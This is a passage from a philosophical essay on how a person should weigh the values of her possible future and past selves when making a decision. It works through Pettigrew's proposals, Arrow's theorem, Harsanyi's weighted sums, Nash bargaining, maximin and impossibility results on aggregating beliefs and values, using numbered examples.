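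A better reason comes from Parfit's point about psychological connections, which usually weaken as selves get further apart in time. A chooser may reasonably care less about a self who shares few of her memories, beliefs and hopes. On this view, time matters only because connections fade, so a chooser who discounts a self for distance and again for weak connection counts the same thing twice. A discount for time alone would not change Ana's ranking, because all three selves are 45 and every total would shrink by the same proportion. A discount for weak connection can give them different weights, since the recruit may have cut herself off from everything Ana cares about now.

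Arif Ahmed objected that weights based on connectedness make preferences reverse over time. Many memories fade within an hour, while others last for decades, so connections weaken quickly at first and then slowly. Suppose a self's weight is 1 now, 0.7 a year ahead, 0.30 twenty years ahead and 0.29 twenty-one years ahead. At 25, Ana prefers a benefit of 5 at age 46 to a benefit of 4 at age 45, because 5 × 0.29 = 1.45 is more than 4 × 0.30 = 1.20. At 45 she prefers the earlier benefit, because 4 is more than 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. Someone could charge her a small fee for each switch and leave her worse off than if she had never switched. Discounting by the same proportion every year avoids this, but connections don't fade at a constant rate.

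Pettigrew accepts that such a person can be exploited but denies that she is irrational. She may never meet anyone who makes the pair of offers that would exploit her, and no other set of preferences would serve her better in every choice she might face. There is also no neutral standpoint from which to say that her later preference is the mistaken one. He also thinks that giving all selves equal weight at all times, the obvious way to avoid reversals, would alienate people from their own decisions.

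### Nearness of values

Shared values are another form of connection. Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of Pyotr, a young Russian count and socialist who signs a document giving his future estates to the peasants. Only his wife Anna can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, because the older man is not, in the sense that matters, the man she made the promise to. Pettigrew concludes that a self should usually get more weight the closer her values are to the chooser's. He would compare only how they value outcomes that the decision might really bring about.

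Pettigrew mainly argues that equal weights make it too easy to give up one's values. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society has one past self, one present self and one future self. If she campaigns for reform, things will improve a little and all three selves will rate her life at 4. If she learns to approve of the oppression, her past and present selves will rate her life at 2 but her future self will rate it at 9. With equal weights, submission scores higher, 13 to 12. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and he thinks the argument also applies to milder cases like Aneri's.

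Pettigrew sees a further advantage in reducing a future self's weight for distance in values as well as distance in time. If only distance in time reduced the retired Fernando's weight, a strong enough desire to keep the money would always prevail. If distance in values also reduces it, a more extreme desire brings a lower weight, and Pettigrew says the two effects balance out. Whether they do depends on how fast the weight falls as the desire grows. Suppose Fernando's present self has a weight of 1 and prefers giving by 4 points, while his retired self prefers keeping the money by *x* points. If the retired self's weight is 2/*x*, he contributes 2 points however strong his desire is, so giving always wins. If his weight is 2/√*x*, he contributes 2√*x* points, so keeping the money wins whenever *x* is above 4.

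Weighting by nearness also gives the present self a second source of influence. Ana at 25 is not in the electorate, but her values help to decide the result if her future selves count for more when they agree with her. If a self's distance from Ana is the sum of the gaps between their utilities, then on the original scale the traveller is at a distance of 6, the parent 14 and the recruit 17. When each self's weight is 1 divided by her distance, travel wins, which is what Ana already wanted at 25. The distances also depend on the scale. With the utilities that the recruit worked out by looking back, her distance from Ana is 12.2, which makes her closer than the parent.

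Burri's example of Fernanda, whose later values are better than her present ones, shows why a chooser might not want to weight future selves by nearness alone. A chooser might also give a self less weight because she distrusts how that self acquired its values. This could apply to the recruit however close she was to Ana.

### What past selves gave up

Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to base a decision partly on what she wanted ten years ago. Richard Hare's example makes this plausible. As a small boy he wanted to drive trains, and it is hard to believe that wish gives a classical scholar any reason to accept a job on the railway.

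Pettigrew replies that past selves can earn a say by making sacrifices. His example is Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician and spent her evenings practising and studying when she would have liked to see her friends. Then she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. Two weeks later, she received two offers on the same day, a university place that she owed to her studying and an invitation to join a band. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to take that hope into account, and Pettigrew argues that Blandine may do the same for her earlier selves.

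He goes further and claims that a self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give those past selves' preferences a minimum weight, which rises with the size of the sacrifice. The duty is weaker if the later self did not seek the benefit and could not refuse it, but the minimum weight stays the same.

Suppose that at 20 Ana gave up a long trip abroad to finish a degree that still benefits her, and that this earlier self prefers travel to the house by 7 points. With the probabilities above, the house leads travel by 2.6 points. To change the result, the earlier self would need a weight of more than 2.6/7, or about 0.37, whichever of the three selves Ana becomes.

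Pettigrew's definition of a sacrifice limits this argument. He thinks that giving something up in the hope of a return is an investment, which creates no duty. Roshni's grandmother therefore made a sacrifice only if she paid for the education so that Roshni would be free to choose university, not to make sure that she went. Similarly, Blandine's earlier selves made a sacrifice only if they studied to give her a choice, not to support a career in music. The argument therefore gives the strongest claim to past selves who wanted to leave the choice open, but they have little to complain about when the later self makes it.

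### Whether a life is a sum of its parts

Adding up weighted scores assumes that the value of a life is *separable* across times, meaning that we can score each period on its own and sum the scores. Some philosophers doubt this. *Aggregating utility across time* gives a simple example. A long life of eleven barely tolerable periods, each worth 1, totals 11 and beats a short, happy life with a single period worth 10, yet preferring the short life is surely not irrational. The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. If we subtract 2 from every period, the long life falls to −11 and the short one to 8, which reverses the ranking.

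Averaging solves these two problems but creates others. It ranks a long life at −10 throughout above a short one at −11, although the long life contains far more misery. It also implies that six happy periods at 10 are better followed by one miserable period at −5 than by three decent periods at 3, since the averages are about 7.9 and 7.7. The essay concludes that a person's utility should be assigned to the whole sequence, and that the preferences that count are the ones she has when she chooses, which would return the decision to the present self.

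Pettigrew's rule avoids part of this objection, because each self rates a whole course of events, not just her own period. All of Ana's selves could prefer a life that gets steadily better to one that gets steadily worse, even if the two contain the same good years in a different order. But the rule still averages across selves. Suppose Ana's life could end at 50 or continue to 80. The shorter life has two selves, who both rate it at 10. The longer life adds a third self, who rates it at 7, while the first two still rate it at 10. With equal weights, the average falls from 10 to 9, so the rule favours the shorter life even if none of her selves prefers it.

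## Rules for combining what the selves value

Averaging is one way to combine the ratings of several selves, but other rules need less information or give each self more protection. To compare the rules, we assume for now that all of Ana's selves share her beliefs and differ only in what they value.

Majority voting uses only each self's ranking, so Ana wouldn't need a common scale. In her original table, the traveller and the recruit prefer travel to the house, the parent and the traveller prefer the house to the donation, and the parent and the recruit prefer the donation to travel. Each of these preferences wins by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though every self's ranking is consistent.

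Whatever Ana chooses, two of the three selves would rather have something else. She could hold the vote in rounds, but then the option she leaves until last always wins. If she starts with the house against travel, for example, travel wins and then loses to the donation. The cycle also lets others exploit her. If she began with the house and followed the majority, she would pay a small fee to swap it for travel, another to swap travel for the donation, and a third to get the house back.

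Some electorates never produce a cycle. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each self likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. With an odd number of selves, the middle self's favourite then beats every other option. Aneri's selves may fit this pattern if they differ only in how much they value conformity over self-direction, because we can place careers on a line between the two. Ana's selves don't fit it. The recruit likes the house least, the parent likes travel least and the traveller likes the donation least, so whichever option we put in the middle will be one self's last choice.

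### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends far beyond majority voting. His theorem covers every rule that turns any combination of rankings into a single consistent ranking of three or more options. With "selves" in place of "voters", he asked for three things:

- *Pareto condition*: if every self prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
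- *No dictator*: there is no self whose ranking always becomes the combined ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the combined order of two options depends only on how each self orders those two.

No rule satisfies all three conditions. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that the theorem also describes dictatorship as the only rule of this kind that satisfies the Pareto condition and independence. Majority voting avoids this result only because it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking.

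The Pareto condition is hard to reject when the selves agree about the facts, but it settles very little for Ana. As long as she spends all the money, no division is better for all three selves than any other.

Pettigrew rejects letting a single self dictate, because Aneri could then not weigh her present values against her later ones. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies Arrow's theorem to the social influences that shape one person's preferences. If these influences conflict, that person must either follow one of them fanatically or compromise.

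Independence is the condition that Pettigrew gives up. His reason comes from the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each self who ranks it last, two for each who ranks it second to last, and so on. Ana's three options each have one first place, one second and one last, so they tie on 6 points. If we add a smaller house, which every self ranks just below the original one, the original house scores 9, travel 8 and the donation 7. The new option breaks the tie even though no self ranks it first and none has changed her ranking of the other three.

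Pettigrew replies that the distance between two options in a self's ranking roughly indicates how strongly she prefers one to the other. If four careers lie between librarian and police officer, she probably cares more about the difference than if the two are adjacent. The usual complaint against the Borda count, that voters will misreport their rankings, is also weaker within one person, because the chooser works with the selves' real rankings. The nearest equivalent would be for Aneri to train herself to hate library work so that police work came out ahead. Still, distance is only a rough measure, because adding the smaller house puts an extra step between the house and the donation in the parent's ranking without making her want the house any more.

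Pettigrew thinks a chooser should use strengths of preference directly when she knows them. In one of his examples, three voters rate option *a* at 10, 4 and 7 and option *b* at 1, 5 and 3. Another three rate *a* at 5, 1 and 6 and *b* at 4, 10 and 4. In both groups the first and third voters prefer *a* and the second prefers *b*, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat the groups alike. But the average ratings favour *a* by 7 to 3 in the first group and *b* by 6 to 4 in the second.

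Arrow used rankings because he doubted that anyone could compare utilities between people. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) therefore presents his theorem as a limit on what a rule can do with rankings alone. If we can say that the recruit would be worse off than the parent, we can use rules that help the worst-off self. If we can say that the recruit would gain more from a change than the parent would lose, we can use rules that add up gains and losses.

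A weighted sum of comparable ratings meets versions of all three conditions. If every self rates one option above another, that option has the higher sum. No self is a dictator as long as at least two have positive weights. If Ana fixes the weights without looking at the ratings, an option's score depends only on the selves' ratings of that option. If she weights selves by the nearness of their values, or rescales their ratings to equal ranges, adding an option can change the weights and so reverse the order of two others.

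*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) offers another solution. It considers preferences over gambles and drops the requirement that preferences never form a cycle. With suitable limits on the preferences people may have, Arrow's conditions then lead to a rule that is a kind of sum. But when the choice is between two outcomes that are both certain, the rule follows the majority and ignores how strongly each self prefers one to the other. Ana's cycle is balanced, so the rule gives no reason to favour any of her three options.

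### Weighted sums

Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. Suppose that the selves rank gambles as well as certain outcomes, and that they agree on the probabilities. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each self ranks gambles by their expected utility.
2. The combined ranking also ranks gambles by the expected value of some function V.
3. If every self is indifferent between two gambles, the combined ranking is too.

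Together these imply that, for some weights wᵢ and a constant *c*:

V(a) = Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a) + c, summed over every self i in the electorate

If the combined ranking also favours any gamble that is better for some self and worse for none, we can take all the weights to be positive.

In the proof, the third premise implies that V depends only on the expected utility a gamble gives each self, since every self is indifferent between two gambles that match in these utilities. The other two premises imply that if a coin toss decides between two gambles, V and every self's expected utility are halfway between their values for the two gambles. Uneven odds give the corresponding weighted average. Because V preserves these averages, it must be a weighted sum of the selves' expected utilities plus a constant.

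The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Ana can't use it to work out whether a large weight reflects the recruit's importance or a small unit. The second premise is also disputed. Suppose Ana has one ticket to leave to either of two selves who would enjoy it equally. The economist Peter Diamond objected that tossing a coin may be better than picking one of them, because it gives both a fair chance. With equal weights, the sum is the same for the coin toss as for giving the ticket to either self.

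Pettigrew argues for weighted averages without relying on gambles. Under his *principle of minimal mutilation*, a combined set of ratings should be no further than necessary from the ratings it combines. Suppose Ana scored each option by the lowest rating any self gives it. All three options on her table would then score 0. Scores of 1 would be closer to every self's ratings. The distance would fall from 10.2 to 9.1 for the parent, from 10.8 to 9.5 for the traveller and from 10.4 to 9.3 for the recruit.

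These are ordinary straight-line distances:

d(A, B) = √ Σ (Aₖ − Bₖ)², summed over every option k

Here Aₖ and Bₖ are the ratings that two sets of attitudes give to option *k*. With this measure, combined ratings that are not a weighted average of the selves' ratings can always be changed to bring them closer to every self's ratings. This is impossible for a weighted average, because any change that brings it closer to one self's ratings moves it further from another's.

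The argument depends on measuring distance in this way. If Ana instead measured distance by adding up the gaps between ratings, she could take the middle rating for each option, which is 4 for the house, 3 for travel and 2 for the donation. These ratings minimize the total distance from the three selves, so no other set of ratings can be closer to all three. But they add up to 9, while each self's ratings add up to at least 12, so they can't be a weighted average of the selves' ratings.

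Pettigrew therefore lists conditions that a measure of distance should meet. Four of them still allow simple addition of the gaps. One of these requires that the distance stay the same when two people add an option that they rate equally. The fifth concerns swaps that make two people disagree about the order of a pair of options. Anya rates archery, badminton, curling and darts at 10, 7, 4 and 1, and her friend Ben rates them at 8, 4, 6 and 2. Anke's ratings are Anya's with archery and badminton swapped, while Aneri's are Anya's with curling and darts swapped. Anya's ratings differ by 3 within each swapped pair and Ben's differ by 4, so Pettigrew thinks both swaps should increase the distance from Ben by the same amount. Squaring the gaps before adding them meets this condition, because the total rises from 18 for Anya to 42 for both Anke and Aneri. Simple addition fails it, giving 10 for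 Anke and 12 for Aneri.

The fifth condition is attractive, but a critic could easily do without it. Minimal mutilation also leaves the weights open, and it allows a dictator, since giving one self all the weight still counts as a weighted average. Pettigrew notes that expected utility is an average of this kind. Suppose that for each way the world might be, Ana has a perfectly informed counterpart who rates each option by how it would turn out there. The average of their ratings for an option, weighted by Ana's credences, is its expected utility. Anyone who accepts expected utility therefore already uses a weighted average to deal with uncertainty, though they may still want another rule for conflicts of value.

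Maximizing a sum can completely sacrifice one self's interests, which is one reason to want another rule. If Ana puts everything into the house, the recruit gets 0, and no loss to her is too large if the others gain more. A small change in the weights can also change the outcome abruptly. When the recruit's weight rises from just below 1.2 to just above it, all the money moves from the house to the group, and the parent's utility drops from 10 to 2. These problems arise partly because the utilities are linear. If each extra pound meant less to a self than the one before, maximizing the sum would often mean dividing the money.

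Adding up the selves' utilities can also count one benefit several times. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) considers a person whose earlier selves enjoy looking forward to later pleasures, while later selves get nothing from past ones. The sum gives more weight to later periods. If an earlier self gets half as much pleasure from anticipating a holiday as the later self gets from taking it, the holiday counts one and a half times. That may be right if anticipation is a real benefit, but a chooser who wanted to treat all periods equally would need to correct for it.

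### Nash bargaining

Bargaining theory starts from what each party would get without an agreement, called their *disagreement point*. A seller who rejects every offer still has her house, so she won't accept a deal that is worse for her than keeping it. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that maximizing the sum of utilities can leave a party worse off than at their disagreement point, so theorists don't usually count it as a solution to a bargaining problem.

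The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the parties' gains:

N(a) = Π (Uᵢ(a) − dᵢ), multiplied over every self i in the electorate

Here dᵢ is self *i*'s utility at the disagreement point, and the rule excludes any option that gives a self less than its dᵢ. If the disagreement point is 0 for all three of Ana's selves, the best division is about 41% for the house, 28% for travel and 30% for the donation. The parent's utility is then about 4.7, the traveller's 4.5 and the recruit's 3.9. The product of these utilities is about 83, compared with 81 for an equal split and 0 for spending all the money on one use.

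Nash's rule does not need a common unit. If Ana triples the recruit's numbers, the product triples for every division, so the best division stays the same. Adding a constant to a self's ratings makes no difference either, as long as Ana also adds it to that self's disagreement point. Nash proved that only his solution is unaffected by these changes and also meets three other conditions. It never picks an outcome when another would be better for one party and worse for none. It treats parties in identical positions alike. And removing outcomes it would not have chosen does not change its choice.

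Two extremely patient bargainers who take turns making offers reach the same solution. This gives Ana little reason to use the rule, because her possible selves will never meet to make offers. Her reasons for using it are Nash's conditions and the protection it gives each self.

She can still give the selves unequal weights by raising each self's gain to a power. If she uses her credences as the powers (0.5 for the parent, 0.3 for the traveller and 0.2 for the recruit), the house gets 67%, travel 14% and the donation 19%. Near-copies of a self then don't skew the result, because their powers add up to the power of the original.

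Choosing the disagreement point is harder. Suppose that, if Ana gave no instructions, the trustees would spend half the money on a house and keep the rest as a fee. The disagreement point is now 5 for the parent, 2 for the traveller and 0 for the recruit. The rule gives each of them this much and divides the other half of the money as before, so about 71% goes to the house. If the trustees would instead put everything into the house, every other division would leave the parent worse off, so the rule would have to choose the house.

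Ana might try to avoid depending on the trustees by setting each self's disagreement point at that self's worst option, but this can go badly wrong. If the developer's offer is on the list, the parent's disagreement point falls to −10 while the others' stay at 0, so any normal division counts as a gain of at least 10 for her. The rule then gives two thirds of the money to travel, one third to the donation and nothing to the house. The parent gets a utility of only 0.7, because the rule counts avoiding the developer as most of her gain.

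In real bargaining, a party who would suffer badly if talks failed often has to accept less. But Ana has no reason to let the parent's fear of the developer weaken the parent's claim to a home. A better disagreement point would be a minimum that Ana could defend as fair to each self, though she would have to use her own judgement to choose it, because the formula doesn't determine it.

Baqaee (2010), in *Intertemporal Choice*, applies bargaining theory to choice over time. He uses four axioms to show that a person should maximise a weighted geometric average of her utilities in different periods, rather than the arithmetic average economists ordinarily use. For two equally weighted periods, the geometric average is the square root of the product. Utilities of 9 and 1 then score 3, while utilities of 5 and 4 score about 4.5. The arithmetic average reverses this ranking, with scores of 5 and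 4.5. The geometric average favours a more even life, but it needs a meaningful zero, because adding the same amount to every utility can change the ranking. If we add 20 to all four utilities, the uneven life scores 24.7 and the even one 24.5.

Geometric averages have another advantage when the selves differ in patience. Suppose one self values a benefit 10% less for each year of delay, and another values it 50% less. With an arithmetic average, a benefit is worth 70% of its immediate value if it comes after one year and 53% if it comes after two, so today they would value a benefit in year two at about 76% of the same benefit in year one. When year one arrives, they would value it at only 70%. A geometric average gives about 67% in both cases, so they have no reason to change their plan. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) proves that weighted geometric averages are the only way to combine discount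 factors while satisfying the Pareto condition, this kind of consistency over time, and a form of independence.

Garrabrant (2022) groups Nash bargaining with several other methods under the name *geometric rationality*. These methods maximise a geometric average, which comes to the same thing as maximising the average logarithm. He argues that Nash bargaining reconciles adding utilities with equalising them. To see how, divide each self's original ratings by the utility she gets from the Nash division:

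| Self at 45 | House | Travel | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2.11 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Traveller | 0.89 | 2.23 | 0 |
| Recruit | 0 | 0.77 | 2.58 |
| **Total** | **3.00** | **3.00** | **3.00** |

On this scale, every division of the money has the same total, so someone who wants the highest sum has no objection to the Nash division. The Nash division also gives each self 1, which suits someone who wants equality. But this agreement depends on choosing the scale to produce it. If Ana knows that the recruit cares more than the others, someone who wants the highest sum will reject a scale that leaves out this difference.

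Garrabrant accepts that his approach conflicts with expected utility theory. In his example, a couple is deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already benefits so much from the possible move to California. An expected utility maximiser can't reason like this, because the chance of California is the same whether the fallback is Atlanta or Boston, and so should not affect the choice between them.

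Ana's Nash division conflicts with Harsanyi's second premise in a similar way. Because her selves' utilities are linear, a gamble with a 41% chance of the house, a 28% chance of travel and a 30% chance of the donation would give each self the same expected utility as the division. The Nash rule ranks that gamble above each of its prizes. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* proves the related result that no aggregation rule can both satisfy the paper's rationality condition and agree with Nash's solution.

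Harsanyi's defenders can say that Alice and Bob care about fairness and should count it as part of the outcome. Moving to Atlanta after Bob has had a good chance at California is then a different outcome from moving there when he has had no such chance, and the couple's preferences may fit expected utility theory. This reply works for the example. But if we are always allowed to add such details to the outcomes, the theory will rule out very few choices, and Harsanyi's theorem will give Ana much less reason to use a sum.

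### Maximin

*Maximin* chooses the option in which the worst-off self does best. For Ana, this means dividing the money so that all three selves do equally well. About 36% goes to the house, 29% to travel and 35% to the donation, and each self gets about 4.3. If several options tie, Ana can compare them by how well the next-worst-off self does.

Since only one of these selves will exist, maximin works like insurance. Ana gets 4.3 whoever she becomes, whereas putting everything into the house would give her 10 if she becomes the parent but 0 if she becomes the recruit. The rule ignores probabilities, so if Ana's credence in becoming the recruit fell from 0.2 to 0.01, 35% of the money would still go to the closed group. Near-copies also have no effect, because a second identical recruit does not change how badly off the worst-off self is.

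Maximin compares how well off the selves are, so its result depends heavily on the scale. Tripling the recruit's numbers would win her all the money under a sum, but it hurts her here because she now looks well off. The donation's share falls to about 9%, with 56% for the house and 35% for travel. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* describes an alternative that avoids this problem, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It gives each party the same proportion of the largest gain she could have made. With disagreement at 0 and a highest rating of 10 for every self, it matches maximin on Ana's original table. Tripling the recruit's numbers doesn't change the division.

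Under maximin, a self who is hard to please can determine most of the allocation. Suppose Ana might also become a malcontent, who rates travel at 1 and everything else at 0. Maximin now puts 91% of the money into travel and the rest into the house. This raises the malcontent's score from about 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers the parent's from 4.3 to 0.9. Nash's rule also favours the malcontent, but less strongly, putting about 62% into travel. Because the rule ignores units, it treats her mild wish to travel as if it were as strong as anyone else's.

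### Comparing the rules

The table gives Ana's results on her original scale, with equal weights. For Nash bargaining, it assumes a disagreement point of 0 for every self.

| Rule | Needs | Guarantees | Gives up | Ana's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Rankings | The order of two options depends only on how the selves rank those two | A consistent overall ranking | No winner |
| Borda count | Rankings | A consistent overall ranking | Independence from irrelevant options | Three-way tie |
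| Weighted sum | Ratings in a common unit, and weights; also a common zero if the choice affects who will exist | The highest weighted total and consistent choices between gambles | Protection for any one self | All house |
| Nash bargaining | Each self's own ratings and a disagreement point | A gain for every self where possible, whatever the units | Strength of desire across selves and consistent choices between gambles | 41% house, 28% travel, 30% donation |
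| Maximin | Ratings with a common unit and zero | The best possible result for the worst-off self | Larger gains for others, probabilities and consistent choices between gambles | 36% house, 29% travel, 35% donation |

If Ana adds up the ratings, all the money goes to the house whether or not she admits the recruit. Admission matters much more under Nash bargaining and maximin, because both favor splits that give something to every self in the electorate. Without the recruit, Nash bargaining would put 83% of the money into the house and 17% into travel. Maximin would put 62.5% into the house and 37.5% into travel, giving the parent and the traveller 6.25 each instead of the 4.3 they get with the recruit. Under either rule, admitting the recruit moves about a third of the inheritance to the closed group.

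## Combining selves who disagree about the facts

The comparison of rules assumed that Ana's selves share her beliefs. Suppose instead that the recruit rates the donation at 10 because she is certain that the closed group is honest about feeding the hungry, and that she would rate it at 0 if the group were dishonest. Ana at 25 has a credence of only 0.2 that the group is honest. If we combine that credence with the recruit's values, the donation gets 0.2 × 10 = 2, less than the 3 that the recruit gives travel.

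Under Nash bargaining with equal weights, the group received about 30% of the inheritance. If Ana replaces the recruit's belief with her own and changes nothing else, the group receives nothing, and about 40% of the money goes to the house and 60% to travel. The recruit is still included with the same weight, but Ana now uses her own beliefs to work out what the recruit's values support.

### Three levels of aggregation

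Pettigrew distinguishes three ways a chooser could combine her possible selves' attitudes. She could combine their final preferences between options. She could combine their expected utilities, which each self calculates from her own credences and utilities. Or she could combine their credences into one set and their utilities into another, then calculate expected utilities from those. Economists call the second method *ex ante* aggregation and the third *ex post* aggregation.

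The choice between them can reverse a decision. Suppose a woman can accept a gamble that affects two of her successive selves. If some event S happens, self 1 gains 5 and self 2 loses 10. If S does not happen, self 1 loses 10 and self 2 gains 5. Refusing gives both of them 0. Self 1 has a credence of 0.9 in S, and self 2 has a credence of 0.1. Their expected utilities for accepting are:

- Self 1: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5
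- Self 2: 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5

Both selves want to accept, but the total is −5 whether S happens (5 − 10) or not (−10 + 5). Both selves will exist, so her life is certain to contain a gain of 5 and a loss of 10.

| What she combines, with equal weights | Accepting | Refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Both prefer it | Neither prefers it | Accept |
| Expected utilities | 3.5 | 0 | Accept |
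| Credences and utilities separately | −2.5 | 0 | Refuse |

The Pareto condition requires her to accept, because every self prefers accepting. Under the third method she refuses, whatever her credence in S, because the average utility is −2.5 whether or not S happens. The weights don't have to be equal for this result. As long as self 1 has between a third and two thirds of the total weight, the weighted average is negative in both cases.

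Pettigrew adopts the third method. He thinks that when people agree on a conclusion for different reasons, we should combine their reasons first and then see what conclusion follows. He gives the example of ten miners trapped in one of two flooding shafts. Two rescuers, Kai and Leo, can block one shaft or neither. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Kai is certain the miners are in shaft A and Leo is certain they are in shaft B, so both think they should block a shaft. But if we give their opinions equal weight, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, so the best plan is to block neither.

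This argument assumes that credences and utilities are real states of mind that explain a person's preferences. Some decision theorists think that only the preferences are real, and that credences and utilities are a convenient way to describe them. On their view, the two selves have no deeper disagreement that the Pareto condition leaves out. Pettigrew rejects this view as a bizarre form of behaviourism. It is hard to explain what is wrong with accepting the gamble without mentioning that the selves disagree about S, which supports his position.

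The third method has its own difficulty, which Pettigrew takes from Matthias Hild. Suppose the woman describes her options as "accept" and "refuse", without mentioning S. Each self's utility for accepting is then 3.5, so the average is also 3.5 and she should accept. If she instead divides accepting into the case where S happens and the case where it doesn't, the average is −2.5 and she should refuse. Hild constructed an endless series of finer descriptions in which the group's preference switches at every step.

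Pettigrew proposes using a description detailed enough to include everything that any of a person's selves ever cares about. Further details, such as Mozart's exact height, won't change any self's utilities. This settles the case of the gamble, because both selves care whether S happens. The proposal is harder to apply when someone can't foresee how her values may change, since she may leave out a detail that will matter a great deal to a later self.

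### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He imagines a poor country with old traditions whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others value the old ways and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing those ways. Mongin argues that an organisation willing to pay for the bridge should not treat this agreement as a reason to build it.

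He argues that a bare preference gives an outside observer no reason to act, because it may express only a taste. The observer has to rely on the reasons behind it. If those reasons conflict, they support neither the shared preference nor its opposite, and the observer needs a further principle to decide between them. In the woman's gamble, the weighted average of utilities is such a principle.

Spurious unanimity is easy to produce. Suppose two selves rank a pair of outcomes in opposite ways, and self 1 thinks some event is more than 50% likely while self 2 thinks it is less than 50% likely. Now consider a gamble that gives self 1's favourite outcome if the event happens and self 2's favourite if it doesn't. Both selves will prefer this gamble to the reverse one. Mongin shows that if credences can divide events finely enough, any difference between the selves' credences guarantees that there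 is an event they place on opposite sides of 50%.

A defender of the Pareto condition might reply that adults are free to bet against each other, even when they can't both be right. But those adults have each agreed to the bet and will bear their own losses, whereas Self 2 hasn't agreed to anything and may not exist until long after the woman has accepted.

### Two impossibility results

We might hope for some cleverer method that combines credences and utilities separately and still respects unanimous preferences. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that there is no acceptable method of this kind. They consider a group that chooses by maximising expected utility, and they make three assumptions:

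1. The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values.
2. If all the members share a belief, the group has it too.
3. The group never chooses an option when its members would all prefer another.

The only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member, whatever the others think.

Their result is about procedures that must work for many possible combinations of beliefs and values. Ana might object that she needs a method for only one set of selves. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, answers this objection by considering a single fixed group. He assumes that every member maximises expected utility with her own credences and utilities, and that the combined preferences also have this form and satisfy a Pareto condition. He also assumes that no member's credences or utilities are simply a mixture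 of the others'.

Under the weaker versions of the Pareto condition, either the combined credences or the combined utilities must then come from one member alone. Under a stronger version, the group must prefer one option to another if it is better for some member and worse for none. No combined preferences can satisfy this version unless the members have identical credences or identical utilities.

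We can see why with two selves. Suppose the combined credences give self 1's credences a weight of β and self 2's a weight of 1 − β, and the combined utilities give the selves weights of w₁ and w₂. Let Eᵢ[Uⱼ] be the expected value of self *j*'s utilities according to self *i*'s credences. The combined expected utility of an option is then:

V = βw₁E₁[U₁] + (1 − β)w₂E₂[U₂] + βw₂E₁[U₂] + (1 − β)w₁E₂[U₁]

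The first two terms combine each self's credences with her own utilities, so they are the expected utilities that the selves would calculate. The last two combine one self's credences with the other's utilities. In the gamble, the first two expected values are 3.5 each, and the last two are −8.5 each because each self thinks the other will probably lose. With equal weights, V = (3.5 + 3.5 − 8.5 − 8.5)/4 = −2.5.

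Neither self's preferences depend on the crossed terms. If the selves differ in both credences and utilities, we can find two options that have the same expected utility for each self but different crossed terms. Both selves are indifferent between these options, so the Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent too. The group can be indifferent in every such case only if βw₂ and (1 − β)w₁ are both 0. Then either one self supplies all the credences and all the utilities, or the group is indifferent between all options.

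Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, notes that some theorists responded by giving up the Pareto condition and others by giving up expected utility for the group. He looks for a third solution, in which the utility of an outcome may depend on the circumstances. Money, for example, may be worth less to someone who is dying. If utilities can vary with the circumstances without limit, the impossibility disappears, but we can no longer work out a person's credences from her preferences. Restricting the variation enough to recover her credences also brings back a limited form of the impossibility.

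### Restricting the Pareto condition

Another solution is to keep the Pareto condition only where agreement is not spurious. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, begin with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each rates winning at 1, dying at −5 and calling the duel off at 0, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six. They can't both be right, so their agreement is spurious. The paper concludes only that society can't use this agreement to justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

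It replaces the Pareto condition with one that applies only to *lotteries*, which it defines as options whose outcomes depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probabilities. If every self is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. The woman's gamble is not a lottery in this sense, because her selves assign different probabilities to S, so the condition does not require her to accept it.

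According to the theorem, a group satisfies this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted combination of its members' utilities and its credences are a weighted combination of its members' credences. The two sets of weights can differ. Further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights and make the combinations averages.

The result about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, which applies because the members agree on the probabilities in a lottery. The result about credences is more surprising, since the condition only covers cases where credences agree. The proof starts with an event that every member thinks has a probability of one half. They are all indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must therefore be indifferent too, so its credence is also one half. Because events can be divided as finely as we like, the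 proof can then show that the group's credence in any event depends only on the members' credences in it, and is a weighted combination of them.

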